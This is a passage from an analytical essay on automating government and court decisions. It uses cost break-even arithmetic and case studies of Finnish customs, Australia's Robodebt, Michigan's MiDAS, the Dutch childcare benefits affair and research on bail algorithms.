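An agency that automates Anna's claim with a four-night limit is still interpreting the words "live together", but the interpretation now comes from whoever chose the limit. Bovens and Zouridis made this argument in 2002, using Dutch student grants and traffic fines as their main examples. They describe agencies moving from a street-level bureaucracy to a screen-level one, where officials worked through computer forms, and finally to a system-level one, where software handles the individual cases. At that stage,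 discretion passes to the people who design the system and translate the law into code.

Moving a decision from an officer to a system's designer changes how errors spread. Suppose an officer who handles 1,000 housing claims a year misunderstands the law on couples. Up to 1,000 households may suffer before anyone corrects the officer. If a designer makes the same mistake in a system that handles 100,000 claims a year, it can affect all of them. The designer may also work for a contractor, know little about benefits and not realise that choosing a four-night limit is a legal question.

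A limit written into a program is much easier to find and correct than an officer's private habits, if the agency publishes it. Lawyers can then read it, researchers can test it on old files, and a court can strike it down for everyone at once. Bovens and Zouridis asked how the constitutional state could control system designers, whom voters and applicants hardly ever see.

In 1980 Austria's Constitutional Court held that an automatic decision could count as the authority's own if the authority had approved the program and the staff who ran it had no room for decisions. In 1987 it added that a decision need not come from the mind of any particular official, but that the authority must have a determining influence on how the computer produces it. This reasoning suits a rule-based program, because anyone who approves the program also approves its answer to every possible input. It works less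 well for machine learning, since nobody knows all the answers in advance. In the notes to the 2026 bill, the government therefore relies on documented tests to make sure a learning system's results match what the authority wants.

Not all discretion can move from officers to designers in this way. In *The Role of Discretion in the Age of Automation* (2020), Petersen, Christensen and Hildebrandt studied child protection in Denmark while the government was planning to standardise laws and remove discretion where possible so that agencies could automate more casework. They found that caseworkers reached their judgements together, by consulting others and drawing on professional skill, whereas supporters of such plans often regard discretion as the arbitrary choice of one official.

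If the study is right, a designer who asks one caseworker for the decision rule will get an incomplete answer, because caseworkers work out part of the decision in conversation with colleagues. A colleague may point out that a family's missed appointments coincide with a parent's night shifts, and that may change how everyone understands the case. The study is good evidence that discretion is not mere whim. It is weaker evidence against automation, because it examined how caseworkers decide and did not measure how often they are right, and a group can consult carefully and still make poor or inconsistent decisions.

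### Discretion in the task or in the rules

Discretion is the freedom to choose a result. It comes from the rules, so a task can be low in discretion because a legislature or agency decided it should be. A legislature creates discretion by writing "may" in a statute and can remove it by writing "must", even though the facts of a case, such as a tenant's hardship, stay the same. An agency can also remove much of it by issuing guidelines.

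Vague terms are harder to remove. Germany tried to make the question about couples easier in 2006 by amending its law on income support for jobseekers. The amended law presumes that partners are willing to support each other if, for example, they have lived together for more than a year or live with a child they have in common. Officials no longer have to start by assessing the couple's feelings. They still need some judgement, because they have to establish that the two are partners and live together, and the couple can rebut the presumption.

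Wording the rule more clearly would not help an office find out where David sleeps. It could only make the benefit depend on something easier to observe, such as his registered address, which may not be where he lives. The office counts a couple's income together because people who share a home and its costs need less help. A test based on addresses would treat David as a stranger even if he paid half the rent, and might treat two friends who share a flat as a couple.

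Such errors can be acceptable. Suppose officers who use the signposts classify 80 of 100 difficult claims correctly, and the address test classifies 70 correctly. The test is less accurate, but it is cheap, it gives everyone with the same address record the same answer, and Anna can work out in advance what she will receive. She can also avoid the lower payment by making sure that David never registers at her flat. The agency has to weigh these effects, and the rule doesn't help because it takes the level of discretion as given. Under the rule, the agency would use officer judgement supported by AI before adopting the address test and full automation afterwards, even though nothing about how Anna and David live would have changed.

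A task can be low in discretion because its questions were always simple or because someone replaced a difficult question with an easy one. Vehicle registration mostly involves questions that were always simple, such as whether the owner has insurance. A housing benefit system with an address test is just as mechanical, but only because the address test replaced a harder question. Before automating a task of this second kind, an agency needs to check how often the two questions have different answers and whether whoever replaced the question had the authority to do so.

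An agency could use a language model to automate Anna's claim without replacing "live together" with a set number of nights. It could give the model her statement, the neighbour's report and the legal signposts, and have it decide whether she and David live together. The task would still require judgement under Bullock and Young's definition, but neither an officer nor a designer would exercise it in the individual case. There would also be no written limit for a lawyer to read or a court to strike down, so the agency would have to test the model on many different couples to find out how it applies "live together".

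## The case for automating low-discretion tasks, tested on real systems

The argument for automating a task whose questions really are simple has four premises. The legal rule and the facts determine the answer, leaving nothing to decide. A machine applies the rule more consistently than people, who get tired and misread forms. Having a person work through the cases therefore adds cost and tedium but no judgement. With enough cases, the savings repay the cost of building the system.

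In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) make a general case for automating low-discretion tasks. They expect a single national system to treat tax, immigration and benefit cases more uniformly than a large staff can. They also argue that mistakes may be easier to fix, because an agency can correct one algorithm instead of retraining many people.

The UNSW Allens Hub (2023), an Australian research centre on technology and law, agrees that automation best suits prescriptive rules. It adds that most government decisions need some discretion to be procedurally fair. For example, a formula may set the amount of a benefit, but someone may still have to hear the claimant's side before the agency stops paying it.

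The premises also depend on each other. Consistency is valuable only if the rule and the facts are right, and an official who seems to add nothing may be the one who finds out the facts.

### How many cases repay the cost

Suppose a system costs €2 million to build, a human decision costs €20 and a machine decision costs €1. Each automated case saves €19, so the agency breaks even after 2,000,000 ÷ 19, or about 105,000 cases.

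This calculation assumes the machine makes no more mistakes than the officials did. If it gets one more case in 100 wrong, and each mistake costs €1,000 to put right, the extra errors cost €10 per case. The saving falls to €9 per case, and the agency needs about 222,000 cases to break even. In general, the break-even number of cases is F ÷ (h − m − e), where F is the fixed cost, h and m are the costs of a human and a machine decision, and e is the cost per case of the machine's extra errors.

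| Cost of extra errors per case | Saving per case | Cases needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | €19 | 105,000 |
| €5 | €14 | 143,000 |
| €10 | €9 | 222,000 |
| €15 | €4 | 500,000 |
| €19 or more | None | Never |

High volume can repay a large fixed cost only if the system saves more on each case than its extra errors cost. With these figures, the system never pays for itself if it gets about one more case in 53 wrong than the officials do. If it makes fewer mistakes than the officials, e is negative and the agency breaks even sooner.

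Agencies can easily underestimate e because their budgets leave out claimants' time, such as two days spent looking for old payslips. The fixed cost may also recur, because programmers have to update the system whenever the law changes. If updates cost €500,000 a year, the savings on the first 26,000 cases each year only cover the updates.

### Finnish customs

Finnish Customs handles so many cases that the fixed cost of automation hardly matters. It reports that it issued about 13.7 million decisions in 2024, and that software made about 13.4 million of them, or 98%, without an official checking or approving them. At that volume, a €2 million system would cost about 15 cents per decision. Human checks can also cost more than the goods are worth. The agency reports in *Efficient interactions and fair competitive conditions* that the average consignment from China was worth €5.61 in 2025,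 so a check that took €20 of an official's time would cost more than three times the value of the goods.

The software follows fixed rules that people wrote and does not learn from data. Nearly all the decisions it makes are approvals. If customs doesn't accept a declaration, an official hears the customer and makes the decision. The software never imposes sanctions. Officials also check some cases that are suitable for automation, choosing them partly by risk and partly at random.

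The practice of automating only favourable decisions has two exceptions. The software may reject a request to invalidate an import declaration before clearance, and it cancels some matters when the customer misses a deadline. But a customer whose declaration lapses in this way can submit a new one.

Automation is much less common when someone wants to change an earlier decision. According to Finnish Customs, software resolved 98.6% of nearly 8.9 million import and export declarations in 2024, but it confirmed only 9,077 of 35,837 amendments to import decisions, or about 25%. *You can receive an automated decision on revision* (2025) explains that since September 2025 the software has also handled certain amendment requests that come with written reasons, but without taking the reasons into account. Reading them could not get the applicant a better result, because the procedure covers only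 requests that customs grants in full and that don't affect the customs value or the tax.

The 98% figure is the share of decisions the software makes and doesn't measure their accuracy. The software relies mainly on importers' declarations, and an importer who understates a shipment's value won't complain when customs accepts the declaration. The agency admits that it can't monitor individual online orders at the current volume or guarantee that the goods are safe. The Finnish figures are therefore good evidence that automation can handle a huge caseload cheaply, but weak evidence that its decisions are accurate.

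Finland also automates some unwelcome decisions. The patent and registration office, PRH, automatically imposes fees on companies that file their accounts late and tells them how to request a review (*Automated decision-making when fees for late submission of financial statements imposed*). Its records contain the date the accounts arrived, so nobody has to estimate whether they were late.

### Robodebt's averaged incomes

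Australia's Department of Human Services ran the Robodebt scheme from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. By law, a benefit depended on the recipient's income in each fortnight, which recipients reported every two weeks. The tax office held only the totals that employers had reported for longer periods, often a whole year. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the software divided each total evenly over the fortnights in the period and compared this average with what the person had reported. If the person failed to explain a discrepancy, the department treated the average as their real income and demanded repayment.

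Suppose Tom earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses his job, and earns nothing for the other 13. The software averages his A$26,000 income over the year and assigns him A$1,000 in every fortnight. Suppose also that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200. Tom correctly receives A$600 in each fortnight without work and owes nothing. But an income of A$1,000 would entitle him to only 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$200, so he appears to have been overpaid A$400 in each of those 13 fortnights, or A$5,200 in total. A 10% penalty brings the bill to A$5,720.

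These errors don't cancel out over the year. Averaging understates Tom's income while he is working, but he claims no benefit then, so the calculation shows no underpayment to offset the false debt.

Averaging would give the right answer for someone with steady pay all year, but such people seldom need unemployment benefits. In an article for The Conversation, Peter Whiteford, an Australian social policy researcher, analysed government data on the recipients. Three-quarters of those affected were on one of two benefits, and he found that only 20% to 40% of people on those benefits had earnings while receiving them. For the rest, any earnings the software assigned to a benefit fortnight were false.

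The department unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). When the department recalculated some of the debts by other means, it found that some people owed at least as much as it had taken from them. The 433,000 therefore include some people who did owe money, and the share who owed nothing is unknown.

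Robodebt automated a task that required judgement and facts that the department did not hold. It had looked ideal for automation because it seemed to involve only comparing two numbers. But the department's records did not show what a person had earned in a particular fortnight, which officials had been finding out before the software replaced them. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which contains extracts from the Royal Commission's report, explains that officers used to review about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to provide more detailed pay records.

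The department also misjudged how much money the additional reviews would recover. It planned 866,857 reviews for three financial years and expected gross savings of A$1.1 billion, or about A$1,270 per review. But a discrepancy did not necessarily mean an overpayment, and the commission thought officers had probably already recovered most of the money in earlier reviews. A break-even calculation overestimates savings when it assumes that the remaining cases will recover as much as those officials chose to examine first.

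The government agreed to pay A$112 million in a first settlement over the errors and up to A$548.5 million more in a second, including legal and administrative costs. The total is about A$1,500 for each person with an unlawful debt. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost at more than A$2.4 billion, which is roughly the sum of the two settlements and the withdrawn debts. The settlements are a better measure of what the mistakes cost the government, since it had no legal basis for claiming the debts. The system also didn't eliminate human work. So many people sought help that the department had to hire short-term staff who lacked the necessary expertise, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

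### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency automated a more serious judgement, using software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to determine whether people had committed fraud when they claimed benefits.

The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan sets out the claimants' account of the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*. MiDAS looked for discrepancies between employers' records and benefit claims. Like Robodebt, it spread income evenly over a period, in this case a quarter. Someone who earned $1,000 a week for four weeks and then lost their job would appear to have earned about $308 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks.

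MiDAS then sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire, which included a question about whether they had intentionally provided false information but did not give the reason for suspecting fraud. If they gave certain answers or failed to reply within ten days, MiDAS classified them as having deliberately misled the agency. It demanded the benefits back plus a penalty of four times that amount, so someone who had received $3,000 could owe $15,000. Many people never saw the questionnaire, because MiDAS reviewed claims from the previous six years and sent questionnaires to online accounts that people no longer used. Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of a later appeal ruling, also reports that the agency's software treated an unreturned questionnaire as grounds for a fraud finding.

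The 93% error rate often reported for MiDAS comes from an early review of about 22,000 automated findings, part of the caseload, which Michigan Public covered in *State review* (2016). The agency later reviewed all 62,784 unappealed fraud findings from the period and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency made the finding | Cases | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
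|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,000 |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 10,000 |
| All cases | 62,784 | 70% | 44,000 |

The agency was reviewing its own work, but it had little reason to exaggerate its errors. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The software was therefore better at detecting overpayments than at detecting fraud. Fraud requires intent, and neither a mismatch between two records nor an unanswered questionnaire establishes it. Because the agency had no evidence about intent, the rule and the available facts were not enough to determine whether someone had committed fraud.

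Findings that involved an investigator held up better than those the software made alone, which suggests that people added some judgement. But the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, so they may have received those with stronger evidence. The agency also later reversed almost half of the findings that involved an investigator, so adding a person was far from enough to fix a bad process.

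Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer identifies. The state also agreed to a $20 million settlement with people MiDAS had harmed (University of Michigan's Ford School, 2024).

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, officials did much of the harm themselves. The tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance to cover part of a family's costs, and parents paid the rest. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share, the authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit. For example, if a nursery charged €10,000, the state advanced €9,000, and the parents could prove payments of only €9,900, they could have to repay the entire €9,000.

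The authority believed that the law required this. The country's highest administrative court agreed for years, but in October 2019 it changed its interpretation and held that the authority could take proportionality into account. The rule had looked mechanical because officials and judges had interpreted it as leaving no discretion. An agency that sorted its tasks by discretion before 2019 would have ranked these decisions among the most suitable for automation.

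From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch national, and the Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials received no explanation of why an application had scored high.

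The model did not cause every case. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's harsh treatment of 232 families, whose benefits it had stopped while investigating a childcare agency. Investigators had targeted the agency's clients as a group. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. Estimates at the time put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and many more came forward later.

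The affair provides no error rate for automated decisions, because officials made the decisions to reclaim money. It undermines the premise about the value of consistency more directly than the other three. If a rule is disproportionate, applying it evenly harms everyone it covers. Software that singles out foreign nationals for checks makes the result worse, even if officials then treat every selected family alike.

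### Could officials have done the same harm?

Defenders of automation can reply that these were bad rules or unlawful policies, and that officials could have applied them too. The Dutch affair supports this, since officials did apply the harsh rule by hand. So does the manual version of Robodebt in 2015, in which staff relied on the employers' totals to raise debts when people did not respond.

People also had several chances to stop Robodebt. In 2014 government lawyers warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and falsely said that the department would not change how it assessed income. Better software would not have prevented the two deceptions described in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), which found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who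 were preparing the proposal and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

The reply is therefore right about where the rules came from. But the same rule can do more damage in an automated system, depending on how many people it affects, how quickly it affects them, and who bears the burden of proof.

At the old rate of 20,000 reviews a year, the department would have needed 43 years to complete its 866,857 planned reviews. By late 2016 it was sending 20,000 notices a week, a rate that would cover them in 43 weeks.

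Clerks could have done this without computers. If a clerk took ten minutes to divide an annual income by 26 and type a letter, all the planned reviews would take about 144,000 hours, or a year's work for about 85 clerks. The old reviews took so long because officers investigated the facts, and most of the speedup came from skipping that step. Still, the savings depended on removing officers from the process, which gave the department a financial reason to drop the investigations. Clerks who saw the files might also have noticed that many of the supposed debtors had been out of work for half the year.

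The system's speed left less time to discover the mistake. The last stage of the limited release involved about 1,000 people, and the department then launched the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating its pilots. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people. Officers working at the old rate would have reviewed fewer than 9,000 files in the same five months.

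This explains the first wave of harm better than what followed. By January 2017 newspapers were running many stories about false debts, and by the end of May a tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions. Yet the scheme resumed after a pause and continued until November 2019. Coglianese and Lai are probably right that one system is easier to correct than a large staff, and the department could have ended averaging for everyone at once. It chose not to, so the people with debts did not benefit from this advantage.

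The change in the burden of proof may have mattered most. An officer could telephone the employer when a letter went unanswered. Because the software could not, its designers had to decide in advance how it would treat a missing reply.

| System | What the decision depended on | What the agency had | If the person did not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish customs | Details of the goods | The importer's declaration | The matter may lapse, and the importer can usually file again |
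| Robodebt | Earnings in each fortnight | An employer's total for a longer period | A debt, often with a 10% penalty |
| MiDAS | Whether the claimant lied on purpose | A mismatch between records | A fraud finding and a fourfold penalty |

In the Robodebt pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the department, so it could expect to raise most of its debts against people who had not replied. It made replying harder by deliberately leaving the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters. It also asked for evidence going back up to five years, although its website had told people to keep their payslips for six months, and some employers had since closed. People who logged on and confirmed their annual income got no warning that the department would average it.

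A fully automated process needs a default for every missing answer. An agency could also instruct its officials to treat silence as an admission, but officials who can make further enquiries have an alternative. Michigan's review shows that silence is weak evidence of fraud. The agency reversed about 70% of the 62,784 fraud findings in the review, even though nobody had appealed any of them.

Automation therefore helped shape the bad policies it carried out. In Australia, it made averaging attractive as a general method, whereas officers had previously used it only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement. In Michigan, it allowed the agency to accuse people of fraud without anyone examining the evidence of intent. The Dutch agency did similar harm without full automation, but there too, officials left it to parents to prove that they had paid.

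The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies using automated decisions provide a clear way to seek review, explain the process in plain language, and release their business rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. Publishing the rules would have helped with Robodebt, because anyone who had worked for part of a year could have spotted the flaw in dividing annual income by 26. A right of review helps less if the agency ignores the results, as the department did with the tribunal's decisions.

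The department could also have tested averaging before it sent any letters. Its officers had already investigated about 20,000 files for each of the years in question, using pay records from employers where necessary. Running the software on a few hundred of those files and comparing the debts it calculated with the officers' findings would have shown how often the software was wrong.

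## Automating because officials decide unevenly

An agency can test software against its officials' past decisions only if those decisions are reliable. In some fields they aren't, because officials decide similar cases very differently. Under Young, Bullock and Lecy's rule, this inconsistency is a second reason to automate, whether the task is simple or complex.

The second reason often conflicts with the first, because officials tend to differ most where they have the most discretion. Two clerks will nearly always agree on whether a car has insurance, so a machine has little inconsistency to remove. Asylum judges have much more discretion, and *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, cites studies that found extreme differences between judges who were assigned cases at random.

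Large variation shows that decisions could be better, but not that a machine would make better ones. In asylum cases it is hard to find out which judge was right, since courts seldom learn what happened to the people they sent back. Bail decisions also vary between judges, but they are a better test because they mainly require predicting whether a defendant released before trial will miss a court date or commit a new crime.

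### Skill, values and noise

Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to each of three judges. The following results are invented, and "misconduct" means missing a court date or committing a new crime.

| Judge | Defendants released | Released defendants with misconduct | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 800 | 120 | 15% |
| Baker | 700 | 84 | 12% |
| Clark | 700 | 105 | 15% |

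Baker and Clark release the same number of people, but 21 more of those Clark releases commit misconduct, so Clark is worse at identifying risky people. Clark may lack skill, for example by relying on a sign that predicts very little. Or Clark's decisions may contain more *noise*, which is variation caused by things irrelevant to the case, such as tiredness. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite evidence that some judges commit the gambler's fallacy, becoming more likely to decide a case one way after a run of decisions the other way.

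Adams and Baker may differ only in their values. Adams releases 100 more people than Baker and has 36 more cases of misconduct. If both judges rank defendants in the same order and Adams releases people further down the list, 64 of the extra 100 go free and do no harm. Whether that is worth 36 cases of misconduct depends on how bad it is to jail a harmless person. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think ideological differences between strict and lenient judges can be differences in values like this, but that ideology can also distort how a judge reads the evidence.

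Judges with similar release rates can still disagree about many defendants. If two judges each released 70% of defendants by drawing lots, they would disagree in 42% of cases.

Automation would remove most of the noise, because a system with fixed settings gives identical answers to identical files. It would also remove differences in skill, since the same system would decide every case. That would improve decisions in the cases Clark would have handled, but might worsen them in Baker's. Differences in values would disappear too, but only because someone had chosen one cut-off for everybody, and nobody can tell from data on misconduct whether Adams's or Baker's cut-off is right. A legislature could settle that question without automation by setting a target release rate and leaving individual decisions to judges.

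### Selective labels

Because of selective labels, researchers who compare a machine with judges don't know what the jailed defendants would have done if released.

The comparison can depend heavily on what is assumed about the missing outcomes. Suppose an algorithm would release 100 defendants with low scores. A judge released 80 of them, 12 of whom then committed misconduct, and detained the other 20. The algorithm's misconduct rate is 12% if none of those 20 would have committed misconduct, and 32% if all of them would have. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, applied best-case and worst-case assumptions like these to bail data from a large mid-Atlantic city in the US. Depending on the assumption, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%.

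If a judge jailed defendants because of something outside their record, such as a threat to a witness, we can't assume that they would have behaved like released defendants with the same record.

Researchers can better estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released when cases are randomly assigned to judges. Suppose a strict judge jails 30% of defendants and a lenient one jails 10%. Their defendants are alike on average, so researchers can use the lenient judge's cases to estimate how most of the people the strict judge jailed would have behaved. They still have to extrapolate or make assumptions about the defendants whom even the most lenient judges jail.

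A court can also randomise the advice. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, did this in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge chooses between cash bail and release on a signature. Suppose there are 1,000 cases with advice and 1,000 without, and each group includes about 750 defendants who would cause no trouble if released. If the judge releases 600 of them without advice and 620 with it, the number given needless cash bail falls from 150 to 130. The researchers can count the 600 and the 620, and they don't need to know the 750 because it is the same in both groups and cancels out when they subtract.

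This method measures the effect of advice exactly, apart from sampling error. The machine never decided any cases itself, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only upper and lower bounds for the comparison with a machine working alone.

### How much better a machine could choose

The best-known evidence for replacing judges comes from New York City. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm that combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. In their simulations, it could reduce crime (mostly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime.

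Differences in values can't explain gains of that size. The additional people strict judges jailed came from across the whole range of predicted risk. If strict judges had simply tolerated less risk, they would have jailed the same people as lenient judges plus the next riskiest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, tending to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious.

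Some of the judges' errors were probably noise. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions rather than the defendants' behavior. Following its predictions would have led to less crime than the judges' actual decisions did. The model had learned the judges' general habits, including the bad ones, but not their day-to-day inconsistency.

Ashesh Rambachan later reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, as Courthouse News reported in *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. An algorithm that took over only the decisions where judges made such mistakes would improve on their results. Whether it should take over all their decisions depends on how one weighs the different errors. His findings therefore support a narrower use of automation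 than the headline figures do. All of these results come from simulations, and no court acted on the algorithm's choices.

### When people override a recommendation

The judges Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied already had decision support. For each defendant, they saw two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation, and they often departed from it. To separate skill from values, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, they calculated how much misconduct would have followed from releasing the 70% with the lowest scores. A judge who differed from the algorithm's designers only in being more lenient would do exactly as well as the algorithm on this test.

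Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and their overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points on average. Nearly 70% of all the judges could have had less misconduct by tossing a coin when they overrode the algorithm. Only 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm, which is about six people if the total was 62, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report.

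The skilled and less skilled judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar records. They also had similar politics and years of experience, although the less skilled judges were much more likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to be how they used facts that the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the recorded facts. The skilled judges did better than the model that imitated them, which suggests that their additional information was useful. The less skilled judges did worse than their model, so whatever they added was mostly noise. For example, they jailed too many people with out-of-state addresses, and they became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing about an unrelated defendant who had committed a violent offence while on release.

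Employers face a similar problem. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2017) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green (best), yellow or red (worst), and managers could still hire whom they liked. The study counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant while passing over one with a better rating. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test didn't measure, those who made more exceptions should have hired better people.

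Among 445 managers and about 91,000 hires, the managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Early departures matter to these firms because they spend weeks training new workers, half of whom leave within about 100 days. The researchers also found no sign that exceptions brought in more productive workers, which could have made up for the shorter stays.

This evidence has two weaknesses. Hoffman and colleagues could not see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have made an exception. They also compared managers who chose to make more or fewer exceptions, not managers whom a firm had randomly given more or less freedom. Even with the exceptions, using the test as advice helped these firms. It increased the average time workers stayed by about 15%, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Testing versus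 Manager Discretion in Hiring*. Tighter limits on exceptions might have helped more.

### A randomised trial of advice

The Dane County trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score that uses age and nine factors about a defendant's criminal history. A fixed formula turns the score into a recommendation for cash bail or release on a signature. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests, and the judge saw the PSA in about half of them.

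| | Judge and PSA agree | Judge releases, PSA recommends cash bail | Judge sets cash bail, PSA recommends release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge did not see the PSA | 69.9% | 20.7% | 9.4% |
| Judge saw the PSA | 75.5% | 17.1% | 7.4% |

When the judge did not see the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the judge's decision differed from its recommendation in about 30% of cases. Seeing the PSA raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points but did not make the decisions measurably more accurate. The judge still departed from about a quarter of the recommendations and showed no clear ability to tell which ones were wrong.

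The PSA alone would have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge did. Ben-Michael and colleagues also report in their introduction that it made significantly more errors overall on two outcomes, failure to appear and new violent crime. Their detailed results support the finding on violent crime better than the one on failure to appear. For failure to appear, the judge was clearly better only if one needless cash bail counts at least 1.63 times as much as one missed court date. For violent crime, the judge was clearly better as long as one needless cash bail counts at least 0.35 times as much as one new violent crime.

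They also asked Llama 3, a language model that anyone can download, to decide the same cases from the facts the PSA uses, and it too was harsher than the judge. Llama 3 is far behind the models of late 2026, so its result is weak evidence of how they would do. But a newer model that received only a short list of facts about age and criminal history would still be limited by having no other information about the defendant.

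The analysis covers about 40% of the trial's cases, so the full results could differ, but its main finding fits the wider literature. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that AI tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions so far. One analysis they cite combined 22 observational studies and found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

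A recommendation can have a modest effect on average but a large one in marginal cases. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without a recommendation and found that a lenient one raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. This result is consistent with judges expecting less blame when someone they release on a lenient recommendation reoffends. If so, the tool may change how judges weigh releasing someone who reoffends against detaining someone who would not have, even if they learn nothing new about the defendant.

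### Why the bail studies disagree

The algorithm would have outperformed most judges in two cities, but the PSA did worse than the judge in Dane County. The studies compared different people, used different algorithms and counted different things as errors.

| Study | Comparison | Algorithm | Measure of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and colleagues | Judges and a simulated machine | Many decision trees, trained on the city's cases | Crime at the same jailing rate, or jailing at the same crime rate |
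| Angelova and colleagues | Judges who see a score, and the score alone | Points score developed for the city | Misconduct at each judge's own release rate |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | Judge with the score, judge without it, and the score alone | PSA with a fixed recommendation | Needless cash bail plus missed misconduct |

The algorithm's sophistication probably matters least. Angelova and colleagues found that their city's simple points score predicted misconduct nearly as well as an algorithm like Kleinberg's. It may matter more that both cities used algorithms built on local cases. Judges in different places may also differ in skill, and if so, the Dane County judge may have been harder to outperform.

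The measure of error probably explains much of the remaining difference. In New York and the mid-Atlantic city, the researchers held the release rate constant, so they compared how well people and machines choose whom to release. In Dane County, the PSA also had a stricter cut-off than the judge. In cases where the judge didn't see the PSA, the judge set cash bail in 25.2% and the PSA recommended it in 36.5%.

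That difference alone can decide the result. Suppose 50 of 1,000 defendants would commit a violent crime if released, which is close to the observed rate of 5%. A score that identified all 50 but recommended cash bail for 365 people would make 315 errors, all of them needless bail. A judge who set cash bail for 252 people and missed all 50 would make 302 errors, 252 of them needless bail and 50 of them missed crimes. With these figures, the PSA could not have made fewer errors than the judge on violent crime, however well it ranked the defendants.

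The Dane County result is therefore good evidence against letting the PSA decide with its present cut-off, but weak evidence that the judge is better at telling who is dangerous. A fairer test of skill would compare the two after adjusting the cut-off so that the PSA recommended cash bail as often as the judge set it.

### Replacing, advising or limiting officials

Results from the mid-Atlantic city come close to confirming Bullock and Young's point that a system can do better than officials on average but worse than the best of them, although the judges there had the algorithm's advice. On average, replacing the judges with the algorithm would reduce misconduct at their existing release rates. That finding came from comparing the judges with a specific algorithm, not from the variation between judges. A similar comparison in Dane County did not support replacing judges.

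When officials differ mainly in values, automation is more drastic than necessary. A common guideline or target rate can bring their decisions closer together, and whoever sets it has to defend the choice openly. When officials differ in skill, advice is a reasonable remedy if they can tell good recommendations from bad ones. The hiring test improved results despite the exceptions, but most judges in the bail studies could not tell which recommendations were good.

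The mid-Atlantic results suggest restricting only some deciders. If the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm kept their discretion and the rest had to follow the algorithm, the city should have less misconduct than under either full automation or the present system. But those judges are hard to identify. If a judge has released 500 defendants and the true misconduct rate is 16%, chance alone typically moves the observed rate by about 1.6 percentage points, so a gap of 2.4 points could easily be luck. With 2,000 released defendants, chance moves it by about 0.8 points, and the same gap would be fairly convincing, but many judges will never have that many cases. Restricting selected judges would also raise objections about judicial independence. An employer can restrict a hiring manager much more easily.

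A court could instead require judges who override the score to give a written reason based on a relevant fact that the score leaves out. In a survey by Angelova and colleagues, the skilled judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less skilled judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Nobody has shown that less skilled judges would make good use of facts the score leaves out, so the court would need to try the requirement in a random sample of cases first.

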